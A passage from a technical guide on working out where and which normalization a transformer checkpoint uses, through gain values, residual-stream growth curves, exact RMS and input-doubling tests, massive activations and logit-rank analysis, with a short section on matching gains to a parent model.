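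If a checkpoint's tensor names are missing, the series of gains that rises more clearly with depth probably belongs to the MLP, and the other to attention.

### Trends that narrow the options

If each block has four gains, how steeply they rise with depth gives some evidence about which ones act on outputs. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models that Srivastava and Kanan trained themselves, the pre-norm input gains grew to about twice their first-block size by the last block. The sandwich-norm model's input gains stayed within the same range, while its output gains grew up to about threefold. The two pretrained sandwich-norm models also have the stronger trend at the output. A series that clearly rises faster than the other three is a good candidate for the MLP's output gain, although the evidence comes from very few models.

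Kim and colleagues tracked output gains while training a 400-million-parameter sandwich-norm model on 30 billion tokens. The gains started near 1 and gradually came to vary with depth. They suggest that the gains adjust how much each sublayer contributes to the residual stream. An output gain can do this directly because the normalization before it has already removed the scale of the sublayer's output.

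An unusually steep rise in the input gains may also come from a fixed multiplier in the code that the checkpoint doesn't record. Layer-Norm Scaling, a variant of pre-norm, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ+1), counting from zero. In a 24-layer model, the last layer's factor is 1/√24, or about 0.20. Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned gains largely cancel this reduction. At the attention input, the gain times the fixed factor never fell below about 0.75 of its first-layer value, so the stored gain in the last layer must have been at least about 3.7 times the first layer's. Running this checkpoint as ordinary pre-norm would make the later layers' inputs several times too large.

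The final norm's gain directly scales the logits, so it doesn't belong in any of these series. In Srivastava and Kanan's longest runs, the logits kept growing because weight decay didn't apply to the final gain, and rounding errors eventually destabilized training. Nguyen and Salazar compared models with and without label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions. Without it, the final gain increased sharply while the gains in the later decoder layers were lower. A large final gain is therefore evidence about the model's confidence rather than the placement of its other norms.

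### Values near 0, exactly 1 or far from 1

Some programs store a gain as w and apply it as 1 + w. This zero-centred convention doesn't change what the model can compute, but misreading the stored values badly distorts the normalization's output. For example, if the normalized vector is (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) and the stored values are (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, 0), zero-centred gains give (1.98, 0.16, 0.63, 0.6). An ordinary RMSNorm would multiply by the stored values directly and give (0.18, −0.04, 0.03, 0), so the sublayer's input would be close to zero.

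Google's Gemma 2 uses zero-centred gains, which is why Srivastava and Kanan plot them as 1 + γ. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 uses the same convention with LayerNorm. Stored values on both sides of 0 are a strong sign of this convention, because ordinary gains start at 1 and few fall below 0. A mean of 0.6 is harder to interpret, since the mean applied gain could be 0.6 or 1.6. The converter for llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, adds 1 to the gains of Gemma 2 and Nemotron-4 when it writes GGUF files. The same model can therefore have gains around 0 in one download and around 1 in a GGUF download, where adding 1 again would be an error.

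If every gain is exactly 1, usually either someone folded the gains or the builders never trained them. Kim and colleagues froze the output gains at 1 in one experiment. Training still had fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than with pre-norm, but learnable gains did slightly better. Training input gains can also help. When Wang and colleagues removed the gains from a 120-million-parameter Llama model, the final loss rose by about 0.028, or by about 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate. Folding is therefore the more likely explanation in a pre-norm model. Some quantization methods, such as QuaRot, rotate the residual stream and have to fold the gains first.

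Rounding is another possible cause. Many checkpoints use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a spacing of about 0.008 just above 1 and 0.004 just below it, so any gain between roughly 0.998 and 1.004 is stored as exactly 1. If the training program also keeps its only copy of the gains in bfloat16, small updates can be rounded away and the gains may stay at 1 throughout training. Srivastava and Kanan kept their gains in 32-bit precision while training their main series of models.

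Folding can reveal the placement, because only gains directly in front of a reading matrix can be folded into it. If two series in a block are exactly 1 and two vary, someone may have folded a sandwich-norm model, in which case the two varying series are the output gains. If a model has two gains per block and all of them are 1, folding could explain this under pre-norm but not under output-norm, where the gains would have to have been frozen. Folding may also be visible in the reading matrices, because an original gain near zero at some coordinate leaves a column of tiny weights at that coordinate in the query, key and value matrices alike.

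Small positive gains may come from the model's initialization. Sirovatka and colleagues start Trinity's input gains at 1 and its output gains at 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. The output gains therefore start at 0.134 in the 56-layer Trinity Nano, 0.177 in the 32-layer Mini and 0.129 in the 60-layer Large. This scaling is meant to limit the size of the summed outputs. Trinity Large has 120 sublayers, and an output with an RMS of 1/√60 has a mean square of 1/60. If the outputs are independent, all 120 together add 2 to the stream's mean square, compared with 120 if the gains were 1.

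Two series near 0.13 and two near 1 would therefore fit a depth-scaled sandwich norm very well. Training moves the gains away from these starting values, but an output gain that tripled from 0.13 would still be only 0.39.

However, small values don't prove that a normalization precedes them. LayerScale, a method from image models, multiplies each sublayer's output by a learned vector that starts near zero, without normalizing the output. A pre-norm model with LayerScale has four vectors of length d per block and can look just like a depth-scaled sandwich norm. LayerRoPE's pre-norm version also multiplies outputs by a gain without normalizing them. Its original form is easy to recognize because it stores only four vectors and 16 scalars, shared by all blocks, and computes each layer's gains from them.

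Gains far above 1 can result from dividing the activation vector by its length instead of its RMS. Nguyen and Salazar do this, so their single-number gain starts at √d, about 22.6 for d = 512. A gain near √d therefore suggests division by length and is equivalent to an RMSNorm gain close to 1.

### Weight decay acts differently on input and output gains

The absolute size of a gain depends partly on the training recipe. According to Wang and colleagues, the code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs in whether it applies weight decay to gains. They explain why this choice has different effects at the input and output of a sublayer.

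An input gain folds into the reading matrix that follows it, so the matrix can compensate for any shrinkage of the gain from decay. If decay acts on the matrix alone, the gain can grow as the weights shrink. In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model of training, the expected size of the gain then has no upper limit, and the loss surface becomes so sharply curved that training suffers. Applying decay to both keeps them in balance.

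An output gain has no reading matrix directly after it, so when decay shrinks the gain, the sublayer adds less to the stream and can lose some of its influence. With sandwich norm, predictions would stay the same if the embeddings and all output gains shrank by the same factor, but decay seldom shrinks everything equally. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-style models with 500 million parameters and switched decay on and off separately for input gains and output gains, counting query and key gains as output gains. The models did better with decay on the input gains and without it on the output gains, which supports the argument that decaying output gains can be harmful.

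Small output gains could therefore come from weight decay as well as from depth-scaled initialization, and large input gains could come from a recipe that decays only the matrices. Decay pulls the stored number toward 0, which means an applied gain of 0 under ordinary storage but 1 under zero-centred storage, so with zero-centred storage it raises gains that are below 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines zero-centred storage with weight decay to keep the gains from growing too large.

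The mathematics also suggests a test of placement. In a simplified model without weight decay, where the gains start at 1 and the matrix at 0, Wang and colleagues show that

γⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² = 1

holds throughout training. Here γⱼ is the gain at coordinate j and ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the matrix column that reads this coordinate. A column of length 0.75 would go with a gain of 1.25. In a real checkpoint, the investigator can correlate each gain vector with the column lengths of the matrices that would read from it under pre-norm. A strong positive correlation would favour an input gain, since nothing ties an output gain to those columns in the same way. The equation is exact only for idealized gradient descent, and practical optimizers such as Adam don't preserve it. A weak correlation is therefore not evidence against pre-norm.

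### Matching the gains to a known model

Gains can also help trace a checkpoint's ancestor. Bin Adil and Aamir list gains and biases among the signals that survive heavy further training. Their tool compares the lengths of these vectors layer by layer, along with a sample of their entries. To make a similar comparison by hand, an investigator can correlate each gain vector with the one at the same position in a candidate parent.

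Comparing gains coordinate by coordinate is safer than comparing their depth curves, because gains rise with depth in most models and the curves of two unrelated models can correlate closely. Other weight statistics have the same problem. In 2025 an anonymous analysis reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in how the spread of the attention weights changes with depth. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated pairs score about 0.3 to 0.7. Matching gains requires a similar baseline from models known to be unrelated.

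The tool made all 13 identifications correctly. Bin Adil and Aamir also scored 107 pairings of unrelated models, and none reached the reporting threshold of 0.90. The highest of these scored 0.66, while the lowest true pair scored 0.94. These results combine the gains and biases with three other signals from the large matrices, so they don't show how accurate the gains would be alone. Bin Adil and Aamir caution that they fitted the probabilities to synthetic models, which makes the rankings more trustworthy than the exact scores.

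The method misses some descendants. The tool compares only models of equal depth, so it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose builders had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Comparing each block's gains with those of every block in the parent could still find the copied layers. Distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs, leaves no trace in the weights. Quantization is less of a problem because it usually leaves the gains readable. For a GPTQ copy, the tool couldn't read the packed matrices and gave no final classification, but it still ranked the true parent first.

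Someone can also disguise a model by shuffling the coordinates of its residual stream and rearranging the weights to match. A coordinate-by-coordinate comparison then fails, but the gain vectors still contain the same numbers in a different order, so sorting both vectors before comparing them reveals the match. Folding the gains and then rotating the stream removes this evidence too. The tool can then only compare the singular values of the large matrices, which a rotation doesn't change.

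## Measuring how the residual stream grows across layers

Gains rise with depth under pre-norm, output-norm and sandwich norm, so their values are often not enough to identify the placement. Running the model gives stronger evidence, because each placement limits how the residual stream can change from one sublayer to the next. The measurements below assume trusted code for running the checkpoint. Without it, it is better to run several candidate designs and compare their predictions.

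### Recording the stream

Published measurements use very different amounts of text. Kim and colleagues took 1,000 samples from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Srivastava and Kanan took 512 from C4, a collection of web pages. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) mostly used ten maths word problems to study Llama and Qwen models. A few hundred passages should be plenty for a curve that describes typical tokens.

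1. Run the model on varied text, such as a mix of prose, dialogue and code.
2. Copy the stream before the first block and after every sublayer. If a normalization follows the addition, copy the stream on both sides of it.
3. Copy each sublayer's output separately, just before the model adds it to the stream.
4. Discard padding, the first token, and any other token with a few enormous entries.
5. Compute the RMS of the stream for each remaining token, take the median at each depth, and plot the medians on a logarithmic scale.

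The first token needs to be handled separately because its vector is often far longer than the others. Srivastava and Kanan leave it out for this reason. Using the median also limits the effect of unusual tokens elsewhere in the text.

Copying each sublayer's output separately avoids a rounding problem. In bfloat16, numbers between 2048 and 4096 are 16 apart. If a stream entry is 3008 and a sublayer adds 5, the entry stays at 3008, and subtracting the old stream from the new one gives 0 instead of 5. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the entire stream in 32-bit precision, but many programs don't do this.

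Papers also report growth using different measures. The length of a vector is √d times its RMS, so both grow by the same factor. If the entries have a mean of zero, variance grows by the square of that factor, so a 4.5% increase in length is a 9.2% increase in variance.

### The curve each placement should produce

Let m be the mean square of the stream's entries for one token, and b the mean square of the vector that a sublayer adds. If c is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, the mean square after the addition is

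m + b + 2c√(mb)

The placements differ in what determines b and in whether a normalization resets m afterwards.

A post-norm model normalizes the residual stream after every addition, so the stream's magnitude does not accumulate across layers. If the normalization has no bias, the stream's RMS stays close to the RMS of the latest gain vector. The plot of RMS against layer is therefore roughly flat, with small steps where the gains change.

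**Output-norm and sandwich norm.** The output gain largely fixes b. If all gains are 1, b is 1 for every token. If the outputs are also unrelated to the stream, c is about 0 and m rises by 1 per sublayer. Kim and colleagues make this argument for sandwich norm, where they expect the variance to increase by a nearly constant step. If the output gains triple with depth, the step is nine times larger by the last block and the curve bends upwards. Even if every output pointed in exactly the same direction as the stream, the RMS would rise by only √b per sublayer, so exponential growth would require output gains that grow exponentially.

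**Pre-norm.** No normalization step limits the size of a sublayer's output, so the curve depends on training. At initialization, every sublayer has similar random weights and receives an input of the same size. Csordás and colleagues point out that the expected size of the output is then the same at every depth, so m rises linearly. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result for whole transformers and confirms it in an untrained model with 192 layers.

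Training can make later sublayers produce larger outputs. Let m be the stream's mean square, b the output's mean square, and c the cosine similarity between the two. If each output's RMS is a fixed fraction a of the stream's RMS, then b = a²m, and every sublayer multiplies m by 1 + a² + 2ac, so m grows exponentially. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also attributes exponential growth to gains that multiply across layers, and notes that outputs parallel to the stream lengthen it faster than perpendicular ones.

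The table compares the two kinds of growth in a model with 64 sublayers. In both, the RMS starts at 1 and ends at about 8.1.

| Sublayers completed | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, if variance grows linearly | 1 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| RMS, if variance grows exponentially | 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.1 |

The total growth is the same in both cases, so the middle of the curve is what distinguishes them. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth in variance appears as a straight line, while linear growth rises steeply and then flattens. The investigator can also plot the increase in m at each sublayer against m itself. The points fall on a horizontal line if variance grows linearly, and on a rising line through the origin if it grows exponentially.

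### What trained models show

Kim and colleagues compared post-norm, pre-norm and sandwich norm in models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, with 24 or 32 blocks, all trained on 30 billion tokens. The post-norm stream stayed stable in size across depth and throughout training. The variance of the pre-norm stream grew roughly linearly with depth at the start of training, but the growth became exponential as training continued. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this change was visible within the first 6.3 billion tokens. The sandwich-norm stream grew much more moderately. All three model sizes showed the same pattern.

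They also trained OLMo 2-style models, which have output-norm and query-key normalization, but compared them with sandwich-norm models only on loss and gradients. The expected curve for output-norm is therefore based on the derivation above.

In OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a pre-norm model with 48 blocks, the residual stream clearly grows exponentially. From layer 5 to layer 41, its norm increases by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, which compounds over 36 layers to 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9-fold, and to about 24-fold in variance. The rate is an average over dozens of prompts, excluding the first token.

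Most of this growth seems to come from the weights. When the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 receive random vectors of a standard size, their outputs still grow by about 4.5% per layer. The combined value and output matrices of the attention heads grow at a similar rate. This may be because a sublayer that reads only a normalized copy of the stream can't easily cancel old information, since normalization removes the stream's true scale. Writing new information at a slightly larger size instead makes the old information a smaller share of the stream.

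Block outputs unrelated to the stream's direction would have to be about 30% of the stream's length to produce 4.5% growth per block, since √(1 + 0.3²) is about 1.045. The actual outputs in GPT-2 XL are smaller than that, so they must point partly in the stream's direction.

The residual stream grows at different rates in other pre-norm models. In GPT-2 small, its RMS rises from about 2 to nearly 16 over 12 blocks, an average of about 21% per block, and the growth is faster than exponential. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows quickly but sublayer outputs grow more slowly. The outputs stay fairly steady in size relative to the stream in the first half of the network, drop sharply around the middle, and recover in the last few layers. Later layers are more stable in Qwen3, especially in the 14-billion-parameter version. Even a model known to be pre-norm therefore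 can't be expected to have a single exponential growth rate.

In some trained pre-norm models, the residual stream doesn't grow exponentially. Kedia and colleagues found that a 48-layer model still matched their linear prediction after 100,000 training steps. A linear curve therefore doesn't rule out pre-norm, although it is also compatible with normalized outputs.

Sandwich norm does not always give the smaller increase either. Srivastava and Kanan say that variance grows even more in their sandwich-norm models than in their pre-norm models, the reverse of Kim and colleagues' result. The stream's starting size may explain some of the difference. If output gains are near 1, a stack of 48 sublayers adds about 48 to the mean square, which is a very large relative increase when the embeddings start near 0.02. Kim and colleagues normalize the embeddings first, so their sandwich-norm stream starts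 much larger.

*SiameseNorm* (2026) groups architectures by how the stream's magnitude changes across layers, and puts sandwich norm with pre-norm because both let the stream accumulate. The growth curve can usually separate post-norm from the rest, but it is weak evidence for choosing between pre-norm, output-norm and sandwich norm.

### Exact tests of the placement

The tests below are derived mathematically from the update formulas, not taken from published experiments. They are stronger than the growth curve because, apart from small deviations due to ε and rounding, they hold for every token, whatever the model has learned.

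Post-norm normalizes the stream itself, so the stream after each sublayer equals γ ⊙ z + β, where z has an RMS of 1. Subtracting the bias β and dividing each entry by its gain γ must therefore give a vector with an RMS of 1. For example, with a gain of (2, 1, 1, 0.5) and no bias, a stream of (3.33, −1, −0.33, −0.17) becomes (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33), whose squared entries average 1.

The investigator should check many tokens, because a pre-norm stream's RMS varies from token to token and might be 1 for one of them by chance. The check should also cover the middle of the network. If the program returns the last stream after the final norm, every placement passes there. Double-norm, which normalizes both the sublayer's input and the sum, also passes at every layer.

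Output-norm and sandwich norm both normalize what each sublayer adds to the residual stream. The added vector is γ ⊙ z, plus any bias, where z has an RMS of 1. Subtracting the bias and dividing elementwise by the output gain γ must therefore give a vector with an RMS of 1. For example, with a gain of (2, 1, 1, 0.5) and no bias, an added vector of (3.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3) becomes (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6), which passes the test because its RMS is 1.

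This test distinguishes depth-scaled sandwich norm from pre-norm with LayerScale, which doesn't normalize the output, so its result varies by token. The test can also identify the output gain when tensor names are missing. Dividing the added vector elementwise by each vector of length d in the block should give a root mean square of 1 for every token only when the divisor is the output gain.

Zero-centred gains need 1 added before the division. Dividing by gains close to 0 magnifies rounding errors, and a gain of exactly 0 removes its coordinate, which lowers the measured RMS below 1. Gemma 4 rescales the stream after each block, so subtracting one block's stream from the next doesn't recover what the sublayers added. The separately copied outputs avoid this problem.

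**Does the sublayer normalize its input?** The first two tests can't distinguish output-norm from sandwich norm, but doubling a sublayer's input can. The investigator doubles the vector that enters one sublayer, for all tokens and before any input normalization, and leaves the stream that bypasses the sublayer unchanged. Under pre-norm and sandwich norm, N(2x) equals N(x) apart from the effect of ε, so the sublayer's output stays the same. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the same property to rescale the stream without affecting the sublayers.

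This test works best in the middle blocks, because ε can affect the result where the stream is small. With an RMS of 0.01 and an ε of 10⁻⁵, doubling the input changes the normalized vector by about 3.6%.

Attention can pass without any input normalization if the model has both query-key normalization and output normalization, as OLMo 2 does. Suppose that the projections have no biases. Doubling all inputs then has these effects:

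- The queries and keys double, but query-key normalization removes the factor, so the attention weights stay the same.
- The values double, so their weighted average and the result of the output projection double too.
- The output normalization removes this last factor of two.

The attention output is therefore unchanged, just as it would be under sandwich norm. The test has to use the MLP, because its activation function doesn't simply scale with its input. OLMo 2 and Llama use SwiGLU, which passes one projection of the input through SiLU and multiplies the result by a second projection. For example, if two hidden units have first projections of 1 and −1 and second projections of 1, their values are 0.73 and −0.27. Doubling the input changes these values to 3.52 and −0.48. The first unit was 2.7 times as large as the second in magnitude and is now 7.4 times as large. The output normalization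 can't undo this change because it can only remove a factor common to both units.

An MLP with plain or squared ReLU and no biases is an exception. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling the input doubles every hidden value, or quadruples it if the ReLU is squared. Normalizing the output would remove this scaling completely.

In that case, the investigator can return to attention and double the input of only one earlier token. Suppose a later token gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens whose values are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The weighted average is (3, 1). Doubling both inputs gives (6, 2), which has the same direction, so normalization returns the same vector. Doubling only the second gives (3, 2), which has a different direction, so the normalized output changes. With input normalization, neither change would affect the output.

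| Placement | Stream passes the RMS test | Added vector passes the RMS test | Attention output unchanged when all inputs double | MLP output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | yes | no | no | no |
| Pre-norm | no | no | yes | yes |
| Output-norm | no | yes | no | no, except with bias-free ReLU |
| Output-norm with query-key normalization | no | yes | yes, if there are no biases | no, except with bias-free ReLU |
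| Sandwich norm | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Double-norm | yes | no | yes | yes |

These tests resolve the ambiguity about the four gains of length d in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which look like sandwich norm in the inventory. Two of them pass the test for output gains, and doubling the MLP's input changes its output.

### Massive activations

A few entries in the stream, called massive activations, can be thousands of times larger than the rest. One common definition requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) notes that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so fixed thresholds can miss it.

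The large values usually belong to one token that attracts much attention but carries little content. This is often the first token, but it can be a punctuation mark or another delimiter. McClendon and colleagues found that its position can differ between training runs of the same design, so they look for the position with the largest values instead of assuming it is the first.

A single such token can badly distort an average over tokens, but it hardly changes the median. In a model with d = 4096, one entry of 3000 contributes 3000²/4096, or about 2,200, to the token's mean square, so the token's RMS is about 47 even if all its other entries are near 1. If the other 511 tokens in a 512-token sample have mean squares near 1, the average mean square is about 5.3 instead of 1.

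*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that massive activations are commonly confined to intermediate layers across models. In GPT-2 XL, the first token's residual stream grows very quickly in the early layers and shrinks after about layer 35, while the streams of ordinary tokens keep growing. Plotting only the first token could therefore wrongly suggest a normalization near the end of the network.

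Removing the affected coordinates is less reliable than removing the affected tokens, because the coordinates can differ even between models with the same architecture. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) locates massive activations at coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2, and at 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of EleutherAI's small pre-norm model Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed, and found no overlap among the versions' three largest coordinates.

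These values also depend on the training recipe. In McClendon and colleagues' experiments, the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. Weight decay also lowered the typical size of the entries late in training. They add that the ratio of the largest entry to the median can rise even as the largest entry shrinks, because the median may fall faster. Both the ratio and the largest entry are therefore worth recording.

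Massive activations can help identify the placement. A vector of width 4096 with an RMS of 1 can't contain an entry larger than √4096, or 64. Under output-norm or sandwich norm, a sublayer could therefore add 3000 to one coordinate only if the output gain there were at least 47. If the stored gain is near 1, such a jump rules out both placements. Under post-norm, the same limit applies to the stream itself.

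### Other designs that change the curve

The residual stream can shrink in later layers even in pre-norm models, as it does in some of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia models, so a falling curve doesn't prove that the model normalizes the stream. These models may have learned to predict the stream's scale well enough to cancel part of it. The RMS test would still show that no normalization acts directly on the stream.

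Scaled embeddings can hide growth in the first blocks. *SiameseNorm* describes a pre-norm model in which rescaling the embeddings raised the stream's initial magnitude from about 2 to √d, or about 45, and flattened the early part of the curve. Google's Gemma models also multiply their embeddings by √d. If each sublayer adds 4 to the mean square, ten sublayers raise the RMS from 2 to 6.6, but only from 45 to 45.4. The mean square rises by 40 in both cases, so plotting its increases instead of ratios shows the growth even when the embeddings are scaled.

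*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) describes Layer-Norm Scaling as a remedy for growing variance. The method can make a pre-norm model look like one with sandwich norm. If sublayer outputs shrink with the square root of depth, as their inputs do, their contributions to the stream's mean square fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Over 32 blocks with two sublayers each, they add up to about 8 instead of 64. The learned gains undo much of this reduction, but in Srivastava and Kanan's 1.3-billion-parameter models, the pre-norm stream still ended with about 3.5 times the variance of the Layer-Norm Scaling stream. Doubling a sublayer's input would still leave its output unchanged, and the added vectors would fail the RMS test, as in any pre-norm model.

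The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* can have a nearly flat curve without post-norm. It uses sandwich norm but divides the accumulated stream by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. Writing hₙ for the output of sublayer n, the update is

xₙ = √((n − 1)/n) xₙ₋₁ + hₙ/√n

At the sixteenth sublayer, the model multiplies the old stream by 0.97 and the new output by 0.25. If the outputs are independent and of equal size, the stream's typical RMS stays constant. The RMS still varies between tokens, so the stream fails the exact test for post-norm. hₙ does pass the test for a normalized output. Networks that keep the stream at a fixed length, such as nGPT, also have flat RMS curves.

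LayerRoPE, by contrast, enlarges the stream even when the model normalizes its outputs. Srivastava and Kanan measured the variance at the end of their 1.3-billion-parameter models and found that adding LayerRoPE made it 4 times as large with pre-norm and 94 times as large with sandwich norm. The method multiplies output gains by a learned factor that grows 6- to 25-fold from the first layer to the last. Each layer's contribution to the mean square scales with the square of that factor, so it grows 36- to 625-fold, and the sandwich-norm curve can become as steep as a pre-norm one. The added vectors still have an RMS of 1 after division by the gain that the program actually applies in that layer.

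## Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm by mean-centering

Before the gain and bias, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both produce a vector with an RMS of 1, so the exact tests for placement give the same results for either formula. The formulas differ only in mean-centering, so a test to tell them apart has to detect whether the model subtracts a mean. The mean of the residual stream is a poor indicator because it is close to zero in most models of both kinds.

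### The direction that LayerNorm removes

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm in terms of the uniform vector **1**. The mean μ of a d-dimensional vector x is the dot product of x and **1**, divided by d. Subtracting μ from every entry removes μ**1**, the component of x along **1**. LayerNorm then rescales the remainder to a length of √d.

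Let θ be the angle between x and **1**, and r the RMS of x. The mean and standard deviation are then

μ = r cos θ and σ = r sin θ

The vector (9, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 4 and an RMS of 5, so cos θ is 0.8 and θ is about 37°. Since sin θ is 0.6, the standard deviation is 5 × 0.6 = 3, as found earlier.

Adding 10 to every entry of (9, 1, 3, 3) gives (19, 11, 13, 13). The deviations from the mean don't change, so LayerNorm still returns (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). RMSNorm divides by the new RMS of 14.3 and returns (1.33, 0.77, 0.91, 0.91) instead of (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6).

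In a pre-norm LayerNorm model, the residual stream passes through a LayerNorm before it reaches any sublayer or the unembedding matrix. Adding the same constant to every coordinate of a token's stream therefore changes no sublayer output or logit, which is why Jiang and colleagues call the mean redundant. The constant stays in the stream until the final norm removes it. The same is true of sandwich norm, but not of output-norm or post-norm, where a sublayer receives the stream without a normalization directly before it.

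LayerNorm's learned gain and bias can't restore the mean it subtracts. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the mean differs from token to token, while the gain and bias are the same for all tokens.

### A small mean fits both formulas

Gupta and colleagues ran one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the stream and the uniform vector. The last column below converts each average angle θ into a ratio of mean to RMS, cos θ.

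| Model | Formula | Average angle | Standard deviation | cos θ at the average angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° | 3.20° | −0.199 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63° | 1.84° | 0.006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88° | 1.84° | 0.002 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° | 1.68° | 0.022 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27° | 1.58° | 0.013 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° | 0.15° | 0.009 |
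| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° | 0.15° | −0.0002 |

In six of the seven models, the average angle is within 1.3° of 90°. This is expected because two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For d = 4096, the angle between a random vector and **1** has a standard deviation of about 0.9°. Gupta and colleagues conclude that mean-centering is redundant when these models run, and they recommend RMSNorm. A small mean doesn't prove that a checkpoint uses LayerNorm, since Llama-3-8B has the smallest average mean in the table and doesn't subtract it.

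GPT-2 XL is the exception, with a mean of about −0.2 times the RMS. A mean this large is weak evidence for LayerNorm, because a drifting mean does no harm in a pre-norm LayerNorm model. But an RMSNorm model could also learn a constant component, and the other four LayerNorm models in the table show no such drift.

The standard deviations separate the two groups better than the averages do. They are at least ten times larger in the LayerNorm models, and the Llama values are well below the 0.9° expected of random vectors. One possible reason is that the mean affects the input to an RMSNorm sublayer, so training can control it, whereas the loss of a pre-norm LayerNorm model doesn't depend on it. The comparison includes only two RMSNorm models, both from Meta, so this is a hint to check on other known models before relying on it.

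The age and type of the model may be a better guide than its average mean. RMSNorm dominates among open-weight language models released after 2023, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), but image models are more varied. Classical vision transformers use LayerNorm, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX apply RMSNorm to queries and keys and use a form of LayerNorm elsewhere. One checkpoint can therefore contain both types, so testing one norm doesn't show which type the others are.

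### Testing a norm's output

An investigator with the original program can identify the formula from a norm's output after removing the gain and bias, which usually give the output a nonzero mean even under LayerNorm. In GPT-J, for example, the angle between the attention norm's output and the uniform vector still varies by 1.69° from token to token.

If you subtract the bias from a LayerNorm output and divide each entry by its gain, the resulting entries sum to zero for every token. For the input (9, 1, 3, 3), this gives (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33) under LayerNorm, which sums to zero, and (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6) under RMSNorm, which sums to 3.2.

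Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, proves a version that works even if the bias is unknown. For every token, a LayerNorm output y satisfies

y₁/γ₁ + y₂/γ₂ + … + y_d/γ_d = β₁/γ₁ + β₂/γ₂ + … + β_d/γ_d

The right-hand side contains only learned parameters, so the sum on the left is the same for every token. Suppose the third entry has a bias of 1. For the inputs (9, 1, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 3, 6), LayerNorm gives a sum of 1 both times, while RMSNorm with the same gain and bias gives 4.2 and about 4.4. The equation also holds for any ε, because ε only changes the scale of the centred vector, whose entries sum to zero at any scale.

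The equation also implies that LayerNorm outputs don't vary along the vector of reciprocal gains, (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d). In RMSNorm, the gains alone don't determine any such direction. To test this, Shirodkar found the direction in which the final norm's outputs vary least over a batch of text and compared it with the vector of reciprocal gains. The absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.99995 in the LayerNorm models and at most 0.12 in the RMSNorm models.

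Rounding rarely hides the difference. For d = 4096, storing LayerNorm outputs in bfloat16 leaves a mean of roughly 0.00002 instead of zero. Under RMSNorm, a token only 0.15° from a right angle to the all-ones vector has a mean of about 0.0026, about a hundred times larger. As in the RMS tests, gains near zero are more of a problem. If a gain is exactly zero, its entry can't be recovered, and the remaining entries have no fixed sum.

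An RMSNorm output also passes if its input already had a mean of zero. To rule this out, the investigator can add 10 to every entry of the norm's input, preferably in 32-bit precision. LayerNorm's output stays the same apart from rounding, while RMSNorm's changes. This test works under any placement because it involves only one norm. Like the placement tests, it has to run in the original program or a trusted port.

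### Counting dimensions in the logits

The direction that LayerNorm removes is also missing from the logits, so the logits can be used to tell whether the final norm is LayerNorm or RMSNorm. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) presents a test for this as part of a method for extracting a model's last layer through its public interface.

The reasoning is easiest to picture with d = 3. Before the gain and bias are applied, RMSNorm outputs can lie anywhere on a sphere, while LayerNorm outputs lie on the circle where that sphere meets the plane perpendicular to **1**. The gain stretches and tilts the circle but keeps it in a plane through the origin. The bias then shifts this plane away from the origin, so the outputs span all three dimensions again, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains.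 Subtracting one output from all the others cancels the bias and leaves vectors that span only two dimensions. The unembedding matrix is linear, so the same subtraction works on the logits.

For a model of width d, the test has four steps:

1. Collect complete logit vectors for clearly more than d different prompts.
2. Subtract the average logit vector over all prompts from each of them.
3. Compute the singular values of the resulting matrix. They measure how far the data extend along a set of perpendicular directions, from the largest extent to the smallest.
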